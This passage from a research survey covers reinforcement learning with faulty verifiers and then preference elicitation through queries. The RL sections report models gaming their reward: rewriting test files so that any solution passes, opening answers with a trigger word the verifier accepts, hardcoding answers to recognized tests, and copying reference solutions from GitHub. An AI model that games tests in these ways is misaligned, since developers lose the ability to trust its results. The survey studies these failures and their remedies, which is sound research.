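With a at 20% and b at 10%, J is 0.7. Correct responses still earn more than wrong ones, but the difference is 70% of what it would be with a perfect verifier. In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi explain that learning should therefore slow down while J is positive and go backwards when J is negative. In one experiment they cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But another model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although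 J was still 0.4, so the formula doesn't fully predict how noise affects learning.

*Systematic* errors depend on something in the prompt or response, such as a particular word, so a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier with deliberate faults. In one run, the verifier accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and usually still solved the sum correctly. In another run, the word was "python", and the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier.

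To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues looked at how the untrained model used various phrases. If responses containing a phrase are common and less accurate than average, rewarding the phrase trains the model to give wrong answers. If they are common and more accurate than average, the model improves at first but stalls once it gets full reward whether or not it solves the sum. Phrases that are rare and appear with wrong answers usually disappear, since correct responses without them also earn reward.

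The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how training turns out. Training stalled when the verifier accepted answers within some distance of the correct one. A verifier that accepted such answers only above or only below the correct one made fewer errors at the start but harmed training more, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

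Systematic rejections of correct answers were much less harmful and usually only delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other filled its responses with repeated English words that the language detector failed to recognize as English.

### Shortcuts that work on many tasks

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can therefore earn the reward by cheating, rewriting the test so that any solution passes.

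When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. They then trained the other six to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. These solutions were chosen because they passed the test, but about 1.2% had passed by cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. The incomplete test had let the cheating examples into the training data, and it later rewarded the models for copying them.

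The list of names that Helff and colleagues found in the train puzzles is a similar shortcut, since it works on every puzzle. Here is how these experiments compare with Zhang's:

| Accepted error | Tasks it works on | Parameters | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bug that the tests miss | one | 1–1.5 billion | 400–800 | no growth |
| The word "python" | all | 1.7 and 7 billion | 500 | collapse |
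| Rewriting the test | all | 7 and 8 billion | a few hundred | 80–90% cheating |
| Listing the trains | all | 7 billion | 500 | growing gap between the two verifiers' scores |

Model size and training length can't explain the difference on their own, because the smaller model in the trigger-word experiments was about as large as Zhang's models and trained for a similar time. Size may still matter, since most of the smaller models that Khalifa and colleagues tested didn't learn to cheat when 1.2% of the examples showed cheating. But three models with 3 billion parameters learned to cheat when the share was 5% to 20%, and one with 8 billion didn't learn to cheat from the original examples.

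Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest in *Wrong the Same Way* that the important factor is how many tasks accept the same mistake. They trained a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters on the 64 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each product, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so its error rate stayed constant while they varied how many products shared the same wrong answer.

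Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked for only one product. When the same wrong answer worked for all 64, the share ended at 16.0% on average. That average depends heavily on one of the ten runs, which reached 56%; the median was 11%. With a learning rate three times as high, however, the share rose by 60 percentage points, and it increased in all ten runs.

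This happens because one network answers every question. Rewarding a mistake on one question also makes the network more likely to make it on others, and rejecting it makes the network less likely to. A mistake that is rewarded on only one question is rejected on all the others. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network, the number of questions that shared the mistake no longer mattered.

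They also derive a rough condition for when a wrong answer spreads. It tends to spread if the verifier accepts it at a higher rate than the model's overall pass rate. The acceptance rate is averaged over the occasions on which the model gives that answer, weighted by how strongly the questions influence one another. If the model passes 60% of the time, a wrong answer that is accepted 40% of the time should become rarer. As the model improves, its pass rate rises, so a mistake that was spreading can start to decline.

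This could reconcile the experiments. Starting from 0 in the largest-number program helps with only one task, while rewriting the test helps with all of them. Li and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the relevant shares in the earlier experiments. It also doesn't fit Zhang's results perfectly. It suggests that mistakes limited to one task should decline, but in two of the three families they stayed level. The settings also differ in that Zhang's models made honest mistakes and had no test file to edit. The same weak tests might be more dangerous with a model that finds a general trick, such as recognizing test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

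### What test suites in use accept

Larger programming tasks leave more room for such tricks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problem reports from real Python projects. For each one, a model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write patches (code changes) that pass the tests without solving the problem, and compared these patches with the developers' fixes.

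In this audit, 22.4% of 49 tasks accepted a wrong patch from the model Claude Sonnet 4. The first version reported 28.6%, but Rajan corrected it because on three tasks the only patches that passed were the developers' fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure rises to 57.8%, so the result depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests. Both models saw part of the developers' fix, which a model in training would not. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 got a wrong patch accepted on 32.0% of tasks.

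These figures count any patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix, though some may be valid alternatives. If only differences on inputs described in the problem report count, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 21.8% of tasks with the excerpt and 10.2% without it. In R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, the audit found wrong patches for 2 to 4 of 16 tasks. The earlier figure was 25%.

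An attack shows what the tests permit, which may differ greatly from what models usually submit. Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for a coding agent. On a case described in the task, 19.4% of them behaved differently from the reference fix. Reviews by language models put the share of wrong fixes at 6.4% to 10.5%. One wrong patch recognized the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a stored table, a general kind of trick that could spread. The share of wrong fixes was 2.3% in a newer set of training data and 0.9% among 1,344 passing patches from the leaderboard of the DeepSWE benchmark. No person checked these verdicts, and Rajan regards the last two figures as lower bounds.

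Repairing a benchmark takes a lot of work and doesn't remove the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an automated audit that flagged 387 of 731 tasks for revision, for reasons including mismatches between instructions and tests. The developers also cut off network access after a model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. According to Rajan, engineers spent 404 hours on the repairs, yet a single round of attacks found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One of these patches was a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

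Tests also reject correct programs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, another training collection. Whenever a test looked too strict, language models wrote an alternative fix that followed the task description and ran the tests on it. On this evidence, the tests for 1,091 tasks reject a valid fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives a likely reason. Developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed code change) to check that particular change, so they can be too strict for other solutions to the same problem.

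A project may not want a patch even if it works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their patches after feedback. The estimate can't be compared directly with Rajan's figure because the target rule is different. Maintainers may reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't suit the project, and such patches count as accepted errors only if the designer wants code that is ready to merge.

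### Adding tests

The most direct remedy is to ask about more inputs. A list of negative numbers would expose the program that starts from 0. The SWE-ABS project strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the researchers first had to remove or revise new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests required details of the reference fix that other valid patches might lack.

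Language models can write additional tests easily, but someone has to run the tests to find out whether they work. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the usable tests written by a model failed on the developers' own fix. In another run, a model acting as judge classified seven of eight weak tasks as repaired by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. A useful new test has to accept the reference fix and reject the wrong patch, and a computer can check both. Checking that the test doesn't reject other valid solutions requires at least one correct program that works differently from the reference.

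Developers don't have to strengthen every test suite equally. In Zhang's experiment, repairing 18 of the 250 suites would have removed about half of the false positives. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. One targeted a wrong answer that all questions accepted, and the other targeted scattered mistakes. Fixing the shared mistake led to an accuracy 8 points higher at one learning rate and 38 points higher at another.

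### Testing the verifier before training

Tests that work well for one program may still run in a faulty checker. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looks for such faults by fuzzing the verifier with generated responses, most of them wrong. Some of the wrong programs print the expected text instead of returning a value, and others contain only the answers to the visible tests. A deliberately weak checker accepted 55.7% of the wrong programs.

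Ray then added checks one at a time to see which helped. In one set of 100 wrong programs, the weak checker accepted 55. Ignoring printed text reduced this to 26, and hidden tests reduced it to zero. That last result applies only to the generated programs, and Ray had chosen both the kinds of mistakes and the checks that catch them. Fuzzing can find many examples of a known kind of mistake, but a person still has to decide which responses are wrong.

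A stricter verifier may also parse fewer responses. Ray compared two existing verifiers for mathematics answers. The first accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses and could parse 90% of all responses. The second accepted none of the wrong responses but could parse only 76% of all responses.

An audit of this kind can sometimes predict what training will do. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a model has to cite the features that led an access-control policy to allow or block an action. The researchers could calculate the right explanation exactly, so they could measure how often a faulty verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher. One verifier, which didn't penalize irrelevant features, did so 20.8% of the time. Training against it taught the model to cite too many features. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from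 0.731 to 0.667. The audit and a short trial run together predicted the kind of failure, but the size of the damage varied between setups.

### Getting a better judge

A stronger model can review programs that the tests accept. In an exploratory study, Zhang had GPT-5.6 read programs from the small trained models without running them. Given one correct program and one accepted but wrong program, it rated the correct one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did so about 89% of the time on the small models' mistakes but only 62% on its own. This suggests that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, but it doesn't show that a model is especially bad at spotting its own, because the two sets of programs came from different models.

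A correct verifier can help even when it is impractical to run at every training step. Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step and the faulty one at the others, which prevented most of the harm when training would otherwise have stalled. When the fault would have caused a collapse, they needed the correct verifier at every second step. The models usually still triggered the fault, but they also learned to solve the problem.

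### Learning only from failures

If none of this is available, a learner can still treat failures as more informative than passes. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured the difference for two models on three programming benchmarks. Every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but 20% to 67% of the programs that passed were also wrong.

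Their method makes failed responses less likely and gives no direct reward to those that pass. It stops lowering the probability of a failed response once that response is much less likely than it was originally. It also scales each update by the share of responses to the same prompt that passed. If two of eight pass, the updates for the six failures are scaled to a quarter of full strength. If none pass, the method makes no update, because there is no evidence that the model can do better.

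After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 52.9% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts across five benchmarks in programming, logic and mathematics. The figure was 48.9% after ordinary RLVR and 46.9% before either kind of training. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar advantage. These results don't measure how often a single attempt succeeds, which is what matters to a user who asks once.

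Unlike the other remedies, this one adds no information about which accepted programs are correct, so the limits proved by Moya and colleagues still apply. Some of the probability taken from failed programs can go to wrong programs that pass. The method also depends on failed programs actually being wrong, which was true for the public tests in these experiments. On SWE-Gym, nearly half of the tasks have tests that reject a valid fix, so the method could teach a model to avoid correct programs.

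## Eliciting preferences over bundles, conditional choices and weighted features

A person's preferences have no test suite for developers to strengthen, so a learner has to ask the person about them. *Preference elicitation* is the study of how to learn preferences with few questions. The number of questions needed depends heavily on the form the preferences take, which the learner usually has to assume in advance.

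### Values for bundles of items

In a *combinatorial auction*, people bid on bundles of items, because a bundle can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. A left shoe is worth little without the right one, and a second pair of shoes may be worth less than the first. With 30 items there are more than a billion possible bundles, so no bidder could state a value for each. The auctioneer wants to divide the items so that their total value to the bidders is as high as possible.

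Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, showed that methods from query learning can solve this problem with two kinds of question:

- A *value query* is "how much is this bundle worth to you?" It plays the role of a membership query, except that the answer is an amount of money.
- A *demand query* is "at these prices, is this your favorite bundle?" The bidder says yes or names a bundle they would rather have. It plays the role of an equivalence query.

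The auctioneer chooses prices so that a demand query tests a whole candidate rule. The auctioneer keeps a candidate set of values for each bidder and finds the best division according to these values. Prices can differ by bidder and by bundle, and are set so that, if the candidate values are right, no bidder would prefer another bundle to the one this division gives them. If a bidder names another bundle, the candidate value of at least one of the two bundles is wrong. Value queries about both show which, and that bundle is the counterexample.

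The candidate values also need a compact form. In an *XOR bid*, a bidder lists some bundles with their values, and any other bundle is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle it contains. XOR bids extend the rules made of ANDs and ORs to amounts of money, and Angluin's method for learning those rules still works.

Suppose Ana would pay $100 for a camera and a lens together, but nothing for either alone. Ben would pay $60 for the camera or $30 for a bag, and no more than $60 for both. The auction could run as follows:

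1. The auctioneer starts by assuming that nothing has any value, sets all prices to zero and offers both bidders nothing. Both say they would rather have all three items, which Ana values at $100 and Ben at $60.
2. For each bidder, the auctioneer removes items one at a time and puts an item back if the value falls. This leaves the camera and lens for Ana, and the camera for Ben.
3. The auctioneer now offers Ana the camera and lens, and Ben the bag. Ana would pay $100 for any bundle with both camera and lens, Ben would pay $60 for any bundle with the camera, and everything else is free. Both say yes.

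Their agreement proves that no division is better. No other division would give either bidder a larger gain over the price or bring in more money at these prices, so none can have a higher total value. The auctioneer established this without learning that Ben values the bag at $30.

Angluin's bounds for rules made of ANDs and ORs also apply here, with bundles in place of terms and items in place of variables. If a bidder lists ten bundles and there are 30 items, 11 equivalence queries and 300 membership queries are enough to learn all the bidder's values. In an auction, each counterexample takes up to two more value queries.

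These numbers depend on the list being short. If a buyer values each of 30 items at $1 and a bundle at the sum of its items, an XOR bid has to list all 1,073,741,823 bundles. Lahaie and Parkes also consider a form that adds up terms for single items and combinations, which needs only 30 terms for this buyer. The learner for this form needs at most 902 equivalence queries and 445,995 membership queries, though 30 value queries would be enough if it were known in advance that values add up. But for a buyer who would pay $1 for any bundle, regardless of its size, the XOR bid needs 30 entries and the sum needs over a billion terms.

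### Dividing the items without learning every value

The auctioneer needs to find a good division of the items, which can take far fewer questions than learning the bidders' preferences. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a collector who would pay $100 for a complete set but at most $50 if any item is missing. The other bidder would pay at most $50 even for everything. Splitting the items is therefore worth at most $100 in total, so the collector should get the whole set. With 30 items, 32 value queries establish this, although the collector could have a different value for each of a billion smaller bundles. Hudson and Sandholm, in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, found that as the number of items grows, the auctioneer needs a fraction of the information bidders would otherwise have to report,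 and that this fraction shrinks toward zero.

The difference can be large even when the preferences have short descriptions. Suppose each of two buyers accepts any bundle of at least a certain size, except one particular bundle of exactly that size. Finding the exception can take at least 145,422,675 value queries with 30 items, because it is a hidden string again. Blum and colleagues find the best division in about nine:

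1. The auctioneer finds the first buyer's minimum size by binary search, then finds two bundles of that size that this buyer accepts.
2. The auctioneer asks the second buyer about the items left over from the first bundle. If the answer is yes, both buyers are satisfied.
3. If the answer is no, the auctioneer gives the first buyer the other bundle. Either the second buyer had refused their one exception, and will accept the new remainder, or the remainder is too small and no division could satisfy both.

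Finding a good division can also be harder than learning the preferences approximately. For example, an auctioneer may have to divide 900 items, arranged in a grid of 30 rows and 30 columns, between two buyers. One buyer accepts any bundle that contains a complete row, and the other accepts any bundle that contains a complete column. With only these preferences, they can't both be satisfied, because every row crosses every column. But suppose each buyer also accepts one extra set, decided by a coin toss for each item. The first buyer accepts the set of all items that came up heads, and the second accepts the set of all items that came up tails. Giving each buyer their extra set satisfies both, but the auctioneer doesn't know how the coins landed.

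A useful question to the first buyer must leave out at least one item from every row, and the answer is yes only if all the missing items are tails. This has a chance of at most one in 2^30, so the auctioneer needs over 500 million value queries on average. A learner that ignored the extra sets would predict almost every answer correctly but miss the one division that matters. However, the problem needs many items, and in a grid of 25 the same bound is only 14 queries.

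Demand queries don't help here if each item has a price and a bundle costs the sum of its items' prices. The set of heads contains about half of all the items, so the buyer will almost always find a complete row cheaper. Lahaie and Parkes allow more flexible prices, which do help. The auctioneer can charge $1 for any bundle with a complete row and nothing for any other bundle, and the buyer then has to reveal the extra set to gain anything. By their bound, 32 equivalence queries and 27,900 membership queries are enough to learn this buyer's preferences. But a price list with a separate entry for each bundle may be hard for a person to use.

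All of this assumes honest answers. Blum and colleagues note that if the auctioneer finds the best division exactly, a known payment scheme makes honesty each bidder's best strategy.

### Language models as bidders' proxies

Few people would answer 300 questions about bundles. A language model can reduce the number by guessing some of the answers, for example that someone who wants an iPad would also like a pencil for it. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, used GPT-4o-mini as a proxy that questions each bidder and bids for them. They simulated auctions with three bidders and six items, and measured how many interactions per bidder it took to reach 75% of the highest possible total value:

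| Proxy | Interactions |
|---|---|
| The learner of Lahaie and Parkes | 10 |
| Language model, without guessing missing values | about 10 |
| Language model that guesses missing values | 4 |
| The same, starting with one open-ended question | 2 |

The improvement therefore came from the guesses and the open-ended question. The proxy lowered each guessed value by 25% to avoid bidding more than the bidder would pay. Guessing was less useful for learning the values exactly. A hybrid that switched to the older learner after ten rounds reached the exact values about ten interactions later than the older learner alone.

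GPT-4o-mini also simulated the bidders in this test, and each bidder answered value and demand queries from an XOR bid that the researchers had stored beforehand. The results therefore don't show how a proxy would cope with people who are unsure or change their minds. Huang and colleagues report that *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), which studies a similar system for ranked preferences, also used simulated users.

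### Choices that depend on other choices

Someone choosing dinner may not think in amounts of money, but in preferences such as "with fish I prefer white wine". A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, is a set of such statements. For each choice, it specifies which other choices matter and which option the person prefers in each case. Here is a CP-net for a dinner with three choices:

| Choice | Depends on | Preference |
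|---|---|---|
| Main course | nothing | fish over meat |
| Wine | main course | white with fish, red with meat |
| Dessert | wine | fruit after white, cheese after red |

Each statement compares two dinners that differ in only one item. Some other comparisons follow from a chain of statements. For example, fish with white wine and cheese is better than fish with red wine and cheese, which is better than meat with red wine and cheese, so the first dinner is better than the third. The CP-net doesn't rank meat with red wine and cheese against fish with red wine and fruit, because the second has the better main course but the worse dessert.

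A membership query here is a question about which of two dinners the person prefers. Alanazi and colleagues give an algorithm that uses only pairs differing in one choice. In the simplest version, every choice has two options and depends on at most one other choice. To learn about the wine, the algorithm could proceed as follows:

1. With fish and fruit, does the person prefer white or red? White.
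2. With meat and cheese, white or red? Red, so the preference depends on the main course or the dessert.
3. With fish and cheese, white or red? White, so it depends on the main course.

Each choice takes two questions, plus a binary search if the answers differ. This dinner takes eight of the 12 possible questions. Twenty choices take at most 135 questions, although there are more than ten million pairs to ask about.

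The number rises quickly if a choice can depend on several others. These are lower bounds for 20 choices with two options each:

| Number of other choices that each choice may depend on | Questions needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | at least 40 |
| 5 | at least 640 |
| 10 | at least 20,480 |
| 19 | 10,485,760 |

The bounds come from the teaching dimension. A person's preferences are hardest to teach when none of their choices depends on another, because the examples have to rule out every possible condition.

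If each choice can depend on up to k others, the algorithm tests each choice against a set of backgrounds in which any k of the other choices appear in every combination. With four choices and k = 2, four backgrounds are enough: 000, 011, 101 and 110, where 0 and 1 are the two options for each of the other three choices. For a fixed k and n choices, the total number of questions grows roughly as n log n. Alanazi and colleagues compare this with an earlier bound by Chevaleyre and colleagues, which grows as n^(k+1).

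An earlier algorithm by Koriche and Zanuttini also uses equivalence queries, so it asks very few questions about choices the person doesn't care about, whereas a learner with only membership queries has to ask about every choice. But an equivalence query would require showing someone a complete CP-net and asking them to find a mistake, which Alanazi and colleagues consider unreasonable for ordinary users.

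Some answers may also be missing or persistently wrong. If a choice depends on k others, each of its statements affects only 2^(n−1−k) pairs, and a learner can't recover a statement if the answers for all of those pairs are missing. When a choice depends on all the others, each statement affects only one pair, so a single missing answer makes learning impossible.

If the missing or wrong answers are spread out, the learner can replace an answer with a majority vote over similar questions. For example, if the diner doesn't say which wine goes with fish and fruit, the learner can change one other choice at a time and ask again. Most of these changes don't affect the wine. With 20 choices that each depend on at most one other, there are 19 similar questions for each original one. The method works if at most 16 of the 19 answers are missing, or if at most seven are wrong. If answers may be wrong,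 the learner has to check every answer, so the maximum number of questions rises from 135 to 2,565.

### Weighted features

Another common assumption is that people add up the good and bad points of an option. Someone looking for an apartment might weight rent, light and commuting time, and accept an apartment if its total score is high enough. This is the halfspace rule from learning with demonstrations, and each yes or no shows which side of the boundary an apartment is on. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) gives two reasons for using weighted sums: optimization software can handle them, and some psychological research on decision making supports them.

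With one feature, such as rent, binary search is enough, but with two features a learner may need to ask about every apartment, as with the points along an arc. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, showed that the learner can avoid this if it can also ask which of two options the person likes more. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It picks 30 cases at random and asks whether the person accepts each one.
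2. It uses comparisons to find the accepted case that the person likes least, which is the one closest to the boundary.
3. It draws the narrowest wedge from that case that contains all the other accepted ones. Moving from the least-liked case toward any of the others raises the score, so every case in the wedge is acceptable.
4. It does the same on the other side with the rejected case closest to the boundary.

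Each round takes at most 60 questions and has at least a 50% chance of settling half of the remaining cases. Settling a million cases therefore takes at most about 2,400 questions on average.

With three or more features, comparisons no longer help in the worst case. Kane and colleagues construct n points and a set of rules that each accept one point or none. Comparing the points' distances from the boundary gives the same results under every rule, so the learner can tell the rules apart only by the yes/no answers, and may need about n of them.

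This construction needs very precise feature values. If each case takes at most B bits to describe, the number of questions grows only as B log n, ignoring smaller factors. For 40 yes/no features, the learner may need a trillion labels to find a single forbidden combination. If the person can also say which of two allowed cases is closer to being forbidden, the learner can change one feature at a time and find the combination with about 40 comparisons. This works only if the person has a sense of degree behind the yes or no. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that comparisons also help with more features if the cases come from a distribution that meets some weak conditions.

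### Questions about whole regions

A learner could also ask about many cases at once, for example, "Would you accept every apartment on this list that costs under $1,500 and is within 20 minutes of work?" *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) studies these *region queries*, which get only a yes or no answer. They are like restricted subset queries, but apply only to the cases in the learner's pool.

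With two features, the learner can always draw two lines that divide the cases into four regions of about equal size. The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable cases is a straight line, so it crosses at most three of the regions. For each region, the learner asks whether every case is acceptable and whether every case is unacceptable. At most eight questions therefore settle about a quarter of the cases. Repeating this on the remaining cases settles a million cases in about 400 questions, without any comparisons.

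For any class with VC dimension d, Kontonis and colleagues show that about d log n region queries are enough to label n cases, and that the regions don't have to be much more complex than the rules. For some classes, using much simpler regions makes the number of questions grow as a power of n. The learner can therefore save questions only by asking more complicated ones. A person may also find it hard to be sure about a whole region, since one overlooked apartment would make a "yes" wrong.

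### An option that everyone accepts

As in the auctions, the learner may only need to find a good option. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, look for an option, such as a way to deploy an AI system, that every stakeholder accepts. The learner can propose mixtures, such as sending 90% of traffic to a capable but riskier model and 10% to a safer one. In one of their examples, none of the three options is acceptable to all three people on its own, but everyone accepts a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15%.

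Each person accepts a mixture if its average value to them reaches their minimum. To learn the boundary between the mixtures a person accepts and rejects, the learner first asks about each option alone. It then mixes an accepted option with a rejected one and uses binary search to find the proportion at which the answer changes. With m options, m − 1 such points determine the boundary.

With many people, the learner proposes a mixture and learns a person's boundary only if that person rejects it. When people far outnumber options, a randomized version learns only a tiny fraction of the boundaries on average, though it still has to check its proposal with everyone. It can also prove that no acceptable mixture exists. The exact guarantees assume that values and minimums come in steps of a known size and that people judge a mixture by its average. Someone who refuses any chance of a disaster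 would not judge it that way.

### Learning rewards when some answers are false

Answers to comparisons can be false too. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes methods in which each answer rules out some possible weights. One of these, by Bertsimas and O'Hair, allows for a limited number of inconsistent answers.

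*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to robots whose reward function can be a neural network. The learner shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. It asks only about pairs on which the remaining candidate reward functions disagree, as with distinguishing inputs for programs. After a batch of answers, each candidate gets one vote for every answer it agrees with. If all answers are correct, the learner keeps only the candidates that agree with the whole batch. The number of questions then grows roughly with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

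A single false answer would remove the true reward, so the robust version removes candidates more cautiously. Suppose a batch has ten answers and at most two are false. If the learner keeps every candidate that agrees with at least eight answers, it always keeps the true reward, but it also keeps more wrong candidates. In simulated tasks such as walking and handling objects, the method did about as well as existing ones when all answers were true, and much better when many were false.

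### What if people don't have such preferences?

All these results assume that people have stable preferences of a particular form. But someone pricing an unfamiliar bundle may make up a value on the spot and give a different one the next day. Lahaie and Parkes acknowledge that bidders may find it hard to value even a single bundle. If a person has no settled preference, the majority answer to a repeated question shows only what that person says most often.

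This matters less when a decision depends on only a few answers. The collector's value for an incomplete set could change every day without changing the best division, as long as it stayed at or below $50. A learner that tries to reconstruct every preference is affected more, because it will treat a change of mind as an error or a contradiction.

Stable preferences can also fall outside the assumed class, and the learner may not detect this. Suppose the diner prefers red wine only when the meal is fish followed by cheese. The algorithm that assumes at most one condition asks about fish with fruit and meat with cheese, and gets the answer "white" both times. It concludes that the diner always prefers white, so it never asks about fish with cheese.

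A weighted sum can lead to a more dangerous mistake. Suppose a patient would accept either of two painkillers alone, but would not accept taking both or taking neither. In a weighted sum, if either drug alone scores high enough to be acceptable and taking neither does not, then each drug must add to the score, so taking both scores higher still. A learner that assumes a weighted sum would therefore conclude from three correct answers that the combination is acceptable.

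Methods that tolerate errors can hide the fact that no candidate matches the intended behavior. If the learner allows for two false answers in ten, and one answer in ten reflects something no candidate can express, it may treat that answer as a mistake and keep a wrong candidate. Without the allowance, the contradictory answers would eventually rule out every candidate, which would at least show that the class was wrong.

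If the assumed class is wrong and we have to add more rules to it, a lower bound on membership queries still holds, because the learner still has to distinguish the original rules, but an upper bound may not. For example, the 135 questions for 20 choices are enough only if no choice depends on more than one other. If some choice does, the learner can finish within 135 questions and still have the wrong answer.

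Santi et al. (2004), in *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, prove that if two classes of bundle values are each easy to elicit, so is their union. An auctioneer who doesn't know which of the two classes describes a bidder can therefore still learn the bidder's values with few questions. The result doesn't help if neither class describes the bidder.

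The learner can also test its result on fresh questions chosen at random. If it predicts 299 answers in a row correctly, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of such questions, whatever form the preferences take. For the diner who wants red wine with fish and cheese, random questions about wine would soon reveal the mistake, because the learner is wrong about one background in four. The patient's case is harder because random questions about medicines might almost never include that combination.

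## People answering questions about a rule they have in mind

People who search a database often know which records they want but can't write the query that finds them. This is especially common for queries about groups of records, such as orders in which every item is in stock and at least one is on sale. Abouzied, Angluin and colleagues (2013), in *Learning and Verifying Quantified Boolean Queries by Example*, studied how a program could work out such a query by showing the user one group at a time and asking whether it matches. The database query is the target rule, and each question is a membership query.

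Their example is a shop that sells boxes of chocolates. Each chocolate has or lacks each of n properties, such as being dark or containing nuts, so there are 2^n kinds of chocolate and 2^(2^n) boxes that differ in which kinds they contain. If the customer could want any set of boxes, the learner has to ask about every box. That takes 16 questions with two properties, 256 with three, and more than four billion with five.

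### Learning a query and checking one

Abouzied and colleagues therefore consider only queries of a form they call *qhorn*. A qhorn query combines two kinds of condition:

- At least one chocolate has certain properties together.
- Every chocolate with certain properties also has another one, and at least one chocolate has them all. The "if" part can be empty, as in "every chocolate is dark".

This class is still too large. Suppose every chocolate must have certain properties, and either all or none of the other properties. A learner that doesn't know which properties are in which group must again search for a hidden string, and may need 2^n − 1 questions.

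Two smaller classes avoid this. In *qhorn-1*, each property appears in only one condition, except that several conditions can share the same "if" part. The number of questions then grows as n log n, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In *role-preserving* qhorn, properties can appear more often, as long as none is in the "if" part of one "every" condition and the "then" part of another. The number of questions grows at most as

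kn log n + n^(θ+1),

where k is the number of conditions in the query and θ is the largest number of separate "if" parts that lead to the same property. If dark chocolates must have nuts and sugar-free ones must too, θ is 2. With 20 properties, the second term is 400 when θ is 1 and 8,000 when θ is 2, so the method suits only queries with a low θ.

Checking a query that the user has already written takes far fewer questions. The number grows only in proportion to k, because the written query determines where any difference from the intended query would have to appear. The questions and their expected answers form a teaching set for the query.

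A small example shows both tasks. With two properties, dark and nuts, the role-preserving class has seven rules. Each box below contains a dark chocolate with nuts and one other chocolate:

| Rule | Other is dark, no nuts | Other is white, with nuts | Other is white, no nuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chocolate is dark and has nuts | no | no | no |
| Every chocolate is dark, and at least one has nuts | yes | no | no |
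| Every chocolate has nuts, and at least one is dark | no | yes | no |
| Every dark chocolate has nuts | no | yes | yes |
| Every chocolate with nuts is dark | yes | no | yes |
| At least one dark chocolate has nuts | yes | yes | yes |
| At least one is dark, and at least one has nuts | yes | yes | yes |

To learn the rule, the program first asks about the first two boxes. If both answers are "no", only the first rule remains. If the answers differ, two rules remain, and asking about the third box decides between them. If both answers are "yes", the last two rules remain, and the program asks about a box containing only a plain dark chocolate and a white one with nuts. Three questions are always enough. Two are not, because they allow only four possible sets of answers and there are more than four rules.

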